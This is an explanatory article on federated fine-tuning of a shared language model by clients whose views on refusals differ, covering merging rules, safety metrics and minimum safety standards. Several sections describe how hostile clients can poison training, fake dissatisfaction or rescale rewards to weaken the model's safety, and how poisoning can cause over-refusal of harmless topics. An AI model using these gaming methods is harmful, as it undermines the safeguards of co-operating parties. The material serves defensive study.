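# Keeping a shared language model safe when many clients train it towards different objectives

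## How many parties train one language model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the result to a server, which merges the results into a new shared model. The name comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They proposed it for phones, whose users may not want to upload the messages they type. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the kind behind chat assistants. They usually start with a model already trained on a great deal of public text and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change how it behaves.

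Suppose a hospital, a bank and a software firm want to share one assistant, but none can give its records to the others. All three will receive the same model. They all want it to be useful and to refuse harmful requests, but they disagree about which requests it should refuse. The bank wants it to refuse any question that might relate to fraud. The hospital's doctors need plain answers about lethal doses, which a cautious assistant would decline to give. The software firm attacks its own systems to find vulnerabilities, so its engineers want an assistant that will write exploits.

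### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and returns the changed parameters, which are the numbers inside the model. The server merges the returned parameters, and the next round starts from the merged model. In the *OpenFedLLM* experiments (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a client took ten training steps per round, and training lasted 100 or 200 rounds.

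The standard merging rule, FedAvg, is a weighted average:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k^{t}, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $\theta_k^t$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of its training examples, and $p_k$ for its client weight. If the hospital has 2,000 examples, the bank 3,000 and the software firm 5,000, their client weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The software firm has as much weight as the other two combined, including on refusals, because it has more data.

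Averaging parameters to produce a working model is easiest to justify when each client takes a single step of gradient descent, moving its parameters against its own gradient $g_k$ with a small step size $\eta$. The average of the results is $\theta^t - \eta\sum_k p_k g_k$, which is the step that one trainer holding all the data would take. With ten steps the two are no longer equal, because from the second step on each client computes its gradient at a different point. This causes client drift, the divergence of local models within a round.

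Averaging models works much better when they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average performed terribly. When they started from the same ones, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg gives clients a common start in every round, so the same reasoning applies. But both networks had the same task, and their images were drawn at random from one collection, so the experiment is only weak evidence that averaging will work for clients with different objectives, such as a bank and a software firm.

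### Adapters

Sending billions of parameters back and forth every round is expensive, so studies of federated language models commonly train adapters instead. The usual kind is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed so that one large model could serve many tasks without a full copy for each. A language model consists largely of big matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W_0$ that it adapts and adds a trainable change to it:

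$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, so $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. With a rank of 8, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from the original model's exact behaviour. In one set-up, Ye, Wang and colleagues trained and sent 4.2 million of 6.7 billion parameters, or 0.06%.

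This saving introduces an error when the server merges the clients' work in the obvious way, by averaging all the $B$ matrices, averaging all the $A$ matrices and multiplying the two averages. Each client changes the model by the product $BA$, and the product of the averages is not the average of the products. If the matrices were single numbers, for example, one client might end with $B = 1$ and $A = 1$ and another with $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both have learned the same change, $BA = 1$, but both averages are 0, so the merged change is 0. Clients that start each round from a common adapter should rarely end up so far apart, but some error remains. *PreLort* (2026) traces it to cross terms, such as the hospital's $B$ multiplied by the software firm's $A$, which no client trained together. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds from round to round.

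The server can avoid the cross terms by multiplying each client's matrices before averaging, then compressing the average back to rank $r$. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) applies this method to a model of images and text, where compression kept about 95% of the averaged change as measured by its singular values. This result doesn't show whether a language model's refusals would survive compression equally well, since they could depend heavily on a small part of the change.

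### Three kinds of local training

The simplest kind of local training uses example answers. Each example pairs a request with the answer the client wants, and training raises the probability of that answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is $-\sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$, so less probable tokens add more to the loss. A client expresses its view of safety through the examples it picks. The bank might include a request for help disguising a transfer, with a polite refusal as the answer.

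Preference pairs carry more information, because they also show the model what to avoid. The client supplies two answers to each request and marks the better one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, whose loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

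where $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$ to the request $x$, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how closely the model should stay to its start. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest correction. Given a request for a working exploit, the bank would mark the refusal as better and the software firm the code, and their training would then push in opposite directions.

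In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of fixed answers. A developer first trains a reward model on preference pairs, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people prefer. The client's model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying from the starting model keeps the answers within the range where the scores are reliable (Rafailov and colleagues). A client can pursue several aims at once by using more than one reward model. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated client one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and its main experiments trained a model of 1 billion parameters. Ye, Wang and colleagues had chosen DPO over reinforcement learning for federated work, partly because DPO needs no separate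 reward model and because unstable training takes a lot of resources to restart across many clients.

### Objective weights and client weights

Two sets of numbers decide how much harmlessness counts in the merged model. An objective weight belongs to one client and says how much that client's training counts one aim against the others. A client weight belongs to the merge. Invented figures for the three clients show how they interact:

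| Client | Examples | Client weight | Objective weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bank | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Software firm | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If all three clients use the same reward models and take one small step from the same parameters, the merged step gives harmlessness a weight of $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.44$. With equal client weights, it would be 0.5. The server can therefore make the shared model more or less cautious by changing the client weights, even if no client changes its objective and perhaps without anyone intending it. The calculation is only approximate when clients take many local steps.

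In FIRM, the objective weights are explicit. Each client recomputes them at every local step from the gradients of its two rewards, while the server counts all clients equally. When clients train on example answers or preference pairs, no one has to specify the weights. They are implicit in the mixture of data, and a client can shift them by adding a few hundred refusals.

### How studies measure safety

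To measure safety, a researcher gives the model a list of harmful requests and has a judge rate the answers. The safety score is the share of answers rated safe. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model carries out. If both use the same requests and the judge gives only two verdicts, the attack success rate is 100% minus the safety score. The "attack" may just be a harmful question asked plainly.

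A model's safety score can depend heavily on how its answers are judged. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, put the requests in AdvBench, a public test set, to a 7-billion-parameter model that ten simulated clients had trained, and scored the answers in several ways. One method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases. Another uses MD-Judge, a language model that classifies each request and answer together as safe or unsafe. With no hostile clients and ordinary chat data from the LMSYS-Chat collection, the safety score was 82.88% by phrase matching and 66.15% by MD-Judge. With data from another collection, WildChat, the scores were 79.04% and 43.27%, which correspond to attack success rates of 21% and 57% for the same model.

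Phrase matching counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions, and counts a harmless answer as a failure if it lacks a stock phrase, for example when it steers the user towards help. In the same study, after the server fine-tuned an attacked model on safe examples, the model scored 84.23% with MD-Judge and 77.31% with phrase matching. Scores from different judges should not appear in the same table column, and a safety score means very little unless the judge and test set are named.

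A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect wrongful refusals, even with a perfect judge. A model that refuses everything would score 100% but be useless to the hospital's doctors. Nourzad and colleagues note that strict harmlessness can lead to evasive or uninformative answers. Ye, Chai and colleagues also report a score on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. That score would expose a model that had stopped working, but not one that writes good essays and refuses to answer a question about paracetamol overdose. To detect such refusals, the three clients need a separate list of requests that sound dangerous but should be answered, and they would have to agree on what goes in it.

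### Why clients' models diverge

An update is the change that local training makes to the parameters. The hospital, the bank and the software firm may send back very different updates, and the right response depends on why they differ.

The clients may have different priorities. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes clients that each hold only one sort of preference, for helpfulness or for harmlessness, and cites a theoretical result that a single model fitted to such a mixture is suboptimal. If, for example, the bank wants a refusal and the software firm wants code in reply to the same request, no single answer satisfies both. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) cites an earlier federated system whose performance fell clearly as preferences diverged, and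 proposes a reward model for each client. Separate reward models are reasonable for matters of taste, but less obviously right for safety, where the clients may want a minimum standard that applies to everyone.

Clients may also agree on priorities but have different data. Ye, Wang and colleagues trained one model across four simulated clients, all aiming for accurate answers. Each client had 5,000 examples of one kind: general, mathematical, coding or financial. The merged model had the best average rank over four tests, but it scored 0.805 on the financial test, below the 0.834 that the finance client reached by training alone. The experiment did not measure refusals.

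A client may also be hostile. A briefing by the European Union's data protection supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where an attacker feeds false data into local training, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the update itself. Ye, Chai and colleagues found that data poisoning alone steeply lowered the merged model's safety score. Their hostile clients trained in the normal way on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

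From the server's side, these causes are hard to tell apart. Ye, Chai and colleagues found no clear grouping when they compared the updates of honest and hostile clients, which they attribute to both kinds of training teaching the model to answer fully and without refusing. The software firm's exploit examples could therefore look much like sabotage, although the firm is honest and only wants something that the bank does not. Expelling the firm would be the wrong response to a disagreement, but negotiating objective weights with a saboteur would be worse. The server also cannot check the data directly, because clients never share their data with it.

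### Institutions, devices and secure aggregation

How much information the server can have about a client depends on the kind of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) contrasts "cross-silo" training, typically among 2 to 100 organisations, with "cross-device" training on up to ten billion phones or other devices. An organisation has a name, is almost always available and can take part in every round, whereas a device has no fixed identity that the server can address, will probably take part only once, and has a chance of 5% or more of dropping out partway through a round. The three clients can sign a contract, and the server can compare the bank's update today with last week's. Neither is realistic for a million phones, whose owners generally lack the expertise to secure them, according to the European Union briefing. The language-model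 experiments described here are closer to cross-silo training, with between 2 and 100 clients, all simulated.

An update can reveal what a client trained on, even if the client never shares the data itself. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word. If that parameter's gradient is not zero, the user typed the word. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

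Suppose the hospital's update is 4, the bank's is 7 and the software firm's is 1. The hospital and the bank agree on a mask of 20, the hospital and the firm on 5, and the bank and the firm on 11. The hospital sends 4 + 20 + 5 = 29, the bank sends 7 − 20 + 11 = −2, and the firm sends 1 − 5 − 11 = −15. The three messages add up to 12, the true total. The real protocol does this for every parameter, with arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit so that each message on its own looks like random noise. If up to a third of the clients drop out, the rest can help the server remove the leftover masks. For FedAvg, each client multiplies its update by the size of its dataset before masking, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples.

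The protection hides individual updates from the server, so neither the server nor a later auditor can inspect the update of a client under suspicion. It also makes it harder to merge adapters by their products, because the server needs each client's $B$ and $A$ to multiply them. The clients could send the products themselves, but those are as large as the original matrices. Privacy is also weaker with only three clients, because if the bank and the software firm share their updates with each other and learn the total, they can subtract their own updates to get the hospital's.

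## Choosing how clients' priorities are combined

A toy model with one parameter shows what averaging does to clients that disagree. Call the parameter $\theta$, and let 0 be the safest setting and 1 the most helpful. The safety loss is $S = \theta^2/2$ and the helpfulness loss is $H = (\theta-1)^2/2$. A client with objective weight $w_k$ on safety minimises

$$L_k = w_k S + (1-w_k)H$$

The slope of $L_k$ is $\theta - (1-w_k)$, so client $k$'s own optimum is $1-w_k$. Suppose the bank, the hospital and the software firm have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the server counts the three clients equally.

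| | Objective weight on safety | Parameter | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Hospital alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Software firm alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| Merged model | 0.467 (mean) | 0.533 | 0.142 |

The merged model is much safer than the firm's own would be, but its safety loss is seven times the bank's.

A single client with the mean weight of 0.467 would end up at exactly the same point, because all the losses have the same curvature. The second derivative of $L_k$ is $w_k + (1-w_k) = 1$, whatever the weight. Every local step therefore closes the same fraction of the gap between a client's model and its optimum, and the average approaches the mean optimum however many steps the clients take per round.

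Real losses are not so regular. If the safety loss were four times as steep, $S = 2\theta^2$, the three clients' optima would be 0.059, 0.2 and 0.692. If the clients trained to their optima before merging, the merged model would be at 0.317, whereas a single client with the mean safety weight would choose 0.222. The merged model would match a safety weight of only 0.35, even though the clients' own weights had not changed. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens in general. FedAvg minimises the average of the clients' losses when they take one local step per round, but with unlimited local training it solves a different problem, averaging the points where each loss is lowest. Ten steps per round fall between these two cases.

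A mean weight may not exist when clients train for different objectives. *FedMOA* (2026) points out that clients can differ in their objectives as well as in how they weigh them, and that plain averaging then mixes gradients for different sets of objectives.

### Why no merging rule settles the trade-off

A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In the toy example, a model at 1.2 is not Pareto-optimal, because moving it to 1 would reduce both losses. Every setting from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal, since any move that lowers one loss raises the other. This includes the bank's choice of 0.2 and the firm's choice of 0.9, even though their safety losses differ by a factor of twenty.

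Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues note that, without further information about preferences, all Pareto-optimal solutions count as equally good. A merging rule cannot supply that information. Minimising a weighted sum of the clients' losses gives a Pareto-optimal model for any set of positive weights, so whoever sets the weights chooses the trade-off. Pareto optimality is still useful for rejecting a merged model that could be improved for every client at once.

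Even Pareto optimality is too demanding to guarantee for language models, because finding a Pareto-optimal model is NP-hard in general. Nourzad and colleagues, who have clients compute their objective weights locally, therefore aim for Pareto stationarity. At a Pareto-stationary point, some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, so no small step improves every objective at once.

### Average, minimum and adaptive rules

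The server can look at how satisfied each client is instead of fixing the weights in advance. Let $r_k$ be the reward that client $k$ gives to an answer. With $N$ clients, the average rule trains the model on $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k r_k$, and the minimum rule trains it on $\min_k r_k$, the reward of the least satisfied client.

In the toy example, the bank is worst off at the merged setting of 0.533, with a loss of 0.136 compared with 0.112 for the firm. The minimum rule minimises the largest of the three losses, which moves the model to 0.5, where every client has a loss of 0.125. This helps the bank, but at any one step the rule uses only what the worst-off client reports.

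Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a rule between the two. It keeps a running score $h_k$ of how well the model has served each client, and gives more weight to clients with low scores:

$$h_k \leftarrow 0.8\,h_k + 0.2\,\bar r_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}{\sum_i e^{(1-h_i)/0.1}}, \qquad r = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k e^{a_k r_k}\Big)$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is client $k$'s average reward in the current iteration, $a_k$ is the client's weight, computed from the previous iteration's score, and $r$ is the combined reward that trains the model. A client whose score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. This weight shrinks as the model improves for that client. The combination usually favours badly served clients, but not always, because the exponential also favours clients whose current reward is high.

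APPA switches to a plain average once the clients' rewards are almost equal, meaning that a fairness index reaches 0.99. The index is the average over all questions of $1/(1+\sigma^2/\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the clients' rewards for a question and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. It is 1 when all clients give the same reward.

Unlike in ordinary federated training, the server holds the language model and does all of its training. It sends the model's answers to the clients, which score them and return only the scores. The weights on clients' priorities therefore apply to rewards rather than parameter updates, and there are no local copies of the language model to diverge. The drawback is that the server receives every client's rating of every answer.

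The scoring relies on a smaller model. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used FedAvg to train a predictor that takes a few examples of a group's survey answers and estimates how the group would answer another question. They trained it on 60% of the groups and tested it on the other 40%, where its alignment score was about 4% higher than that of the same predictor trained centrally. The federated version converged in 634 rounds and the central version in 1,180 epochs, but each round contained six local epochs, so this doesn't show that federated training needed less computation.

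### Tests on opinion surveys

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared an earlier version of the adaptive rule with the average, the minimum and the maximum. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys, with each country as one client. In one task the model estimated how popular each answer was, and in the other it ranked the answers. The ranking results below use the Borda score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for placing the top answers correctly.

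| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and the most even scores, but the worst-off country did best under plain averaging. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but the results table lists that figure as the average score. The minimum rule, which is meant to help the worst-off country, produced the lowest score for the worst-off country. A plausible reason is that it discards most of the available feedback at every step.

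The rules differed even less on the popularity task. When the researchers trained on Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, the adaptive, average and minimum rules all had an average distance of 0.05 and a worst-group distance of 0.06. The maximum rule had 0.03 and 0.07, so it did better for the typical country but worse for the worst-off one. The adaptive and average rules probably performed so similarly because they were the same rule for most of the training. This version of the adaptive rule switched to plain averaging at a fairness index of 0.9, and the starting model already scored 0.98 on this measure.

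The APPA experiments raised the threshold to 0.99 and added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They also added a second dataset, OpinionQA, in which the clients are demographic groups within the United States, such as Republicans or people earning over $100,000. The baselines were the average and minimum rules, the original models, and models fine-tuned on the most common answer across all groups. Each cell below gives the average Borda score, followed by the worst-off group's score, on questions held out from training.

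| Survey and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Global, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Global, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

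APPA did best throughout on the global survey. Srewa and colleagues report an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-off group, which matches the first row, where APPA scored 0.461 and the average rule 0.359. But the original Gemma model already scored 0.434 for its worst-off country. Fine-tuning on the most common answer cut this to 0.329, and all three rules started from the fine-tuned model. The average rule recovered a little of the loss, while APPA recovered all of it and ended 6% above the original. The Llama results are clearer evidence against averaging. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama, the average rule raised the average score from 0.461 to 0.526 but lowered the worst-off country's score from 0.450 to 0.417.

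Results on the American survey were mixed. The minimum rule did better for the worst-off group with Llama and Qwen, and the average rule had the higher average with Gemma. Fine-tuning on the most common answer, which is not designed to protect minorities, gave worst-group scores of 0.318 with Gemma and 0.239 with Qwen, both slightly above APPA's. The scores have no error ranges, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

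APPA did better at estimating popularity, with the highest average and worst-group scores on each survey's main measure in five of six combinations. The exception was Qwen on the American survey, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size. Adaptive weighting looks like a sensible default for opinion questions. There is some evidence that plain averaging can hurt a minority, but weaker evidence that APPA reliably helps the worst-off group more than the minimum rule does.

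### Limiting how far client weights can move

The adaptive rule can, in principle, give one client nearly all the weight. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues put an explicit bound on this. In FedMGDA+, clients train locally and send updates as usual. The server scales each update $g_k$ to length 1, then chooses the client weights $p_k$ that make the combined update as short as possible:

$$\min_{p}\; \Big\|\sum_k p_k\, g_k\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k \ge 0,\;\; \sum_k p_k = 1,\;\; |p_k - p_k^0| \le \epsilon$$

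The $p_k^0$ are the client weights agreed at the start. At $\epsilon = 0$ the weights stay at these values, as in FedAvg. At $\epsilon = 1$ they can move freely, and if the shortest combined update isn't zero, a small enough step along it lowers the loss of every participating client. Training stops when no such step exists. Intermediate values of $\epsilon$ weaken this protection but limit any one client's influence.

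Under a rule that never harms a participant, the final model depends heavily on where training starts. In the toy example with $\epsilon = 1$, a very cautious starting model at 0 moves up only to 0.2, because going further would hurt the bank. A very permissive one at 1 moves down only to 0.9, where the firm's loss would start to rise. The safety loss is 0.02 from the cautious start and 0.405 from the permissive one. Bounding the weights narrows this range: with starting weights of one third, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no scaling step, the stopping points are 0.463 and 0.603. A group using such a rule should therefore negotiate the choice of starting model too.

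The scaling step is meant to stop clients from exaggerating. If the server always follows the client with the largest loss, a client can take control by adding a constant to the loss it reports. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues tested this on census data split between two clients, one with 413 people with doctorates and the other with 32,148 people without. When the doctorate client inflated its loss, overall accuracy under this worst-case rule fell from 83.3% to 81.9%, not far above the 81.1% from training on that client's data alone. The doctorate client's own accuracy also fell, from 77.9% to 74.3%, because it had too few examples to train a good model. FedMGDA+ stayed at 83.2% whatever constant the client added, because adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its gradient.

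Scaling limits the length of an update but not its direction. A client that wants fewer refusals, or pretends to, still pushes the model in that direction with its full permitted weight. The experiments used small classifiers for images and census records, so it is still unclear how the method behaves with language models. The server also has to see each update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

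### Giving each client its own model

If no single trade-off suits everyone, the clients can share what they have in common and keep separate models. Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025), in *FedPref*, do this without telling the server anyone's objective weights. All clients start in one cluster, and each round goes as follows:

1. Each client trains its own model on its own weighted sum of the objectives.
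2. The server compares the updates in pairs. It keeps only the largest entries in each layer, computes the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) and averages over the layers.
3. Each client receives a personal average of the models in its cluster, in which similar clients count for more.
4. If a cluster's mean model has almost stopped moving, the server splits the cluster in two and keeps similar clients together.

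The FedPref experiments used five reinforcement-learning environments with 10 or 20 clients, and no language models. The results are still informative about averaging because the experiments varied how strongly the clients disagreed. In a simulated lunar lander with several objectives, FedAvg earned an average reward of 31.5 when the clients had similar objective weights. When the weights were spread as far apart as possible, it earned −55.6, while clients training alone earned 18.5. The better of FedPref's two variants in each setting earned 38.9 with similar weights and 29.5 with the widest spread.

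FedPref didn't always perform best. In a mining-cart environment with widely spread weights, clients did best alone (−1.70, against −2.21 for FedPref), and with similar weights plain FedAvg was slightly ahead. FedAvg also did best in a lander with continuous controls when the researchers drew the weights uniformly at random. So clients with different priorities sometimes gain little from cooperating, and plain averaging may be enough for clients with similar priorities.

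*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* is the closest test for language models. Each client summarises its preference pairs as a short list of numbers, and a shared predictor uses the list to estimate which of two answers that client would prefer. The server then trains one language model with DPO, using the predictor to label pairs of the model's own answers. The model also takes the list as input, so it can behave differently for each client with the same parameters.

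The experiments used HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Half the clients held only helpfulness pairs and half only harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against those of a frozen baseline. With Gemma-2B and ten clients, ordinary federated DPO won 52% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, while the personalised model won 73% and 96%. With 100 clients, both did worse. Federated DPO won 41% and 75%, and the personalised model won 60% and 92%. The personalised model also worked for clients that had not taken part in training, once it had a summary of their preferences.

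A further test with Qwen-2, a model with half a billion parameters, varied the mix of clients. With a single shared preference predictor (FedBiscuit), the harmlessness win rate was 78.2% when eight of ten clients cared about harmlessness and 70.2% when only two did. The personalised model's rate fell less, from 90.3% to 87.2%. This is direct but small-scale evidence that who joins a federation affects how harmless the shared model is.

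However, a win rate only measures which of two answers a judge prefers, so a model could win most comparisons and still carry out some of the worst requests. Personalisation also removes a protection that a shared model gives, because the bank's caution no longer restrains a model tuned to the software firm's wishes. This is acceptable if only the firm is at risk, but less so if its model helps someone attack the bank. The paper warns that extreme personalisation may reinforce harmful biases and calls for safety guardrails.

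### From opinions to refusals

The comparisons of average, minimum and adaptive rules all used opinion questions. A typical question is whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount. A model that spreads its estimates across the answers can score fairly well for every country. A request for a working exploit leaves less room for compromise, because a partial exploit may satisfy neither the bank nor the software firm.

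The countries also disagreed less than the three clients do. Before any training, Gemma's average score on the popularity task was 0.682, and its score for the worst-off country was 0.672. In their 2025 comparison, Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be relatively easy to align across groups, and they suggest testing on preferences that conflict more.

A more basic problem is that a rule for protecting the worst-off client protects it regardless of what it wants, so the rule can make the model more or less safe depending on which clients are outnumbered. In the toy example with nine clients like the bank and one like the software firm, averaging puts the model at 0.27, with a safety loss of 0.036. The minimum rule puts it at 0.5 to protect one client in ten, and the safety loss rises to 0.125, more than three times as high. With nine software firms and one bank, the same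 rule would move the model from 0.83 to 0.5 and make it much safer.

Adaptive weighting can give one client almost all the influence over training. Suppose nine cautious clients each have a running score of 0.9 and one client that dislikes refusals has 0.3. APPA's formula would give that one client about 98% of the weight until its score improved. Nobody has tested this on refusals, and the other clients would eventually regain weight as their scores fell, but a good deal of harmful training could happen first.

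A client could also fake dissatisfaction. The server sees only scores, so a hostile client could give every answer a low score but score harmful answers slightly higher, which would both raise its weight and push the model towards harmful answers. FedMGDA+'s bound would limit the damage from such a client, but it would equally limit the protection of an honest minority. The clients could avoid some of this by first agreeing on a minimum level of safety and using the rule only for trade-offs above it.

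## Setting a minimum for safety

The bank, the hospital and the software firm can define a minimum for safety in three ways. They can require every client to give harmlessness a minimum weight in its training objective, or to train on a minimum share of safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. They can also limit how much harm the merged model does on an agreed measure, regardless of how the clients train it. Weights and data shares are easier to write into a contract because each client can comply on its own, but only the limit on harm applies to the merged model itself.

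### A minimum objective weight

In the toy example with one parameter, the bank, the hospital and the firm put weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on safety. Suppose they agree that the merged model's safety loss must be at most 0.08. The safety loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the parameter can be at most 0.4. If the clients are weighted equally, their mean weight on safety must therefore be at least 0.6.

| Floor | Firm's effective weight | Parameter | Safety loss |
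|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.142 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.433 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| 0.5, firm doubles its helpfulness reward | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.104 |

A floor of 0.4 fails and a floor of 0.5 just passes. But in the last row the firm keeps its weight at 0.5 and doubles the scale of its helpfulness reward. Its loss becomes

$$0.5\,S + 0.5\,(2H) = 1.5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}S + \tfrac{2}{3}H\right)$$

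which has the same optimum as a loss with a safety weight of one third. The model then fails the test, although no client broke the rule. The figure of 0.104 assumes that clients train to their optima before merging. With one local step per round the result is worse, 0.118, because the firm's loss is now also steeper and pulls harder on the average. If the firm multiplied its helpfulness reward by nine, its effective weight would be back at 0.1, as if there were no floor.

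The firm isn't necessarily cheating. The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers depends on its data and training settings, so a weight of 0.5 can have quite different effects for two honest clients with different reward models. The group could give everyone the same reward models, or rescale each reward so that its scores have the same spread on a shared set of answers.

Even with the scale fixed, the result depends on the other clients. The floor of 0.5 passes only because the bank is far above it. If the bank also dropped to 0.5, the safety loss would be 0.125, which fails. If the server weighted clients by the dataset sizes given earlier (0.3 for the bank, 0.2 for the hospital and 0.5 for the firm), the mean would be 0.59 and the safety loss 0.084, which narrowly fails. A floor of 0.6 would pass with any mix of clients, but that floor can be calculated only because the toy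 losses are known exactly, which is never true of a language model.

A minimum weight on safety stops a client from ignoring safety altogether, but it does not guarantee a particular outcome. The preference vector that Nourzad and colleagues offer each client steers the weights without setting a minimum, so it does not stop a client from ignoring safety.

### A minimum share of safety examples

Clients that train on example answers have no explicit objective weights, so the natural way to set their minimum is as a share of the data. The clearest figures come from *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), which is about an attack but includes a baseline trained without an attacker. In that baseline, ten simulated clients fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Each client had 500 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general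 instructions, and made ten passes over its data in each of 30 rounds. The server merged the adapters with FedAvg.

In one version, 15 of each client's examples (3%) were safety examples. MD-Judge gave the merged model a safety score of 95, compared with 38.5 without safety examples. The paper's safety test has 200 harmful requests, half from AdvBench and half from a similar set called HarmBench, so these scores correspond to 190 and 77 safe answers. Chance could account for about three points either way in the higher score, but not for the 56.5-point gap. Helpfulness hardly changed, at 4.23 and 4.24 out of 5 on the opening questions of MT-Bench.

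Just 15 examples per client have a surprisingly large effect. Al Mamun and colleagues, explaining a different result, suggest that a model with earlier safety training has already learned to refuse, so fine-tuning can bring out refusals more easily than it can teach new behaviour. If that also explains the effect here, the same share would have less effect on a model that had never learned to refuse.

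The comparison covers only 3% and 0%, so it doesn't show whether 1% would be enough or whether 5% would cause needless refusals. More importantly, all ten clients had the same share of safety examples, and none wanted fewer refusals. The software firm could meet a 3% floor with 15 refusals to questions about bombs and still add 50 working exploits. If only one client in ten complied, safety examples would make up 0.3% of all the training data. The server could not detect either case directly. More refusals are also not always better, since the same paper shows that a hostile client can use refusal examples to make the shared model reject harmless topics.

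Reserving a share of the training data for safety adds little overhead and seems effective among clients that already agree. But like a weight, it only controls what goes into training, so the group would still have to test the merged model to know whether it worked.

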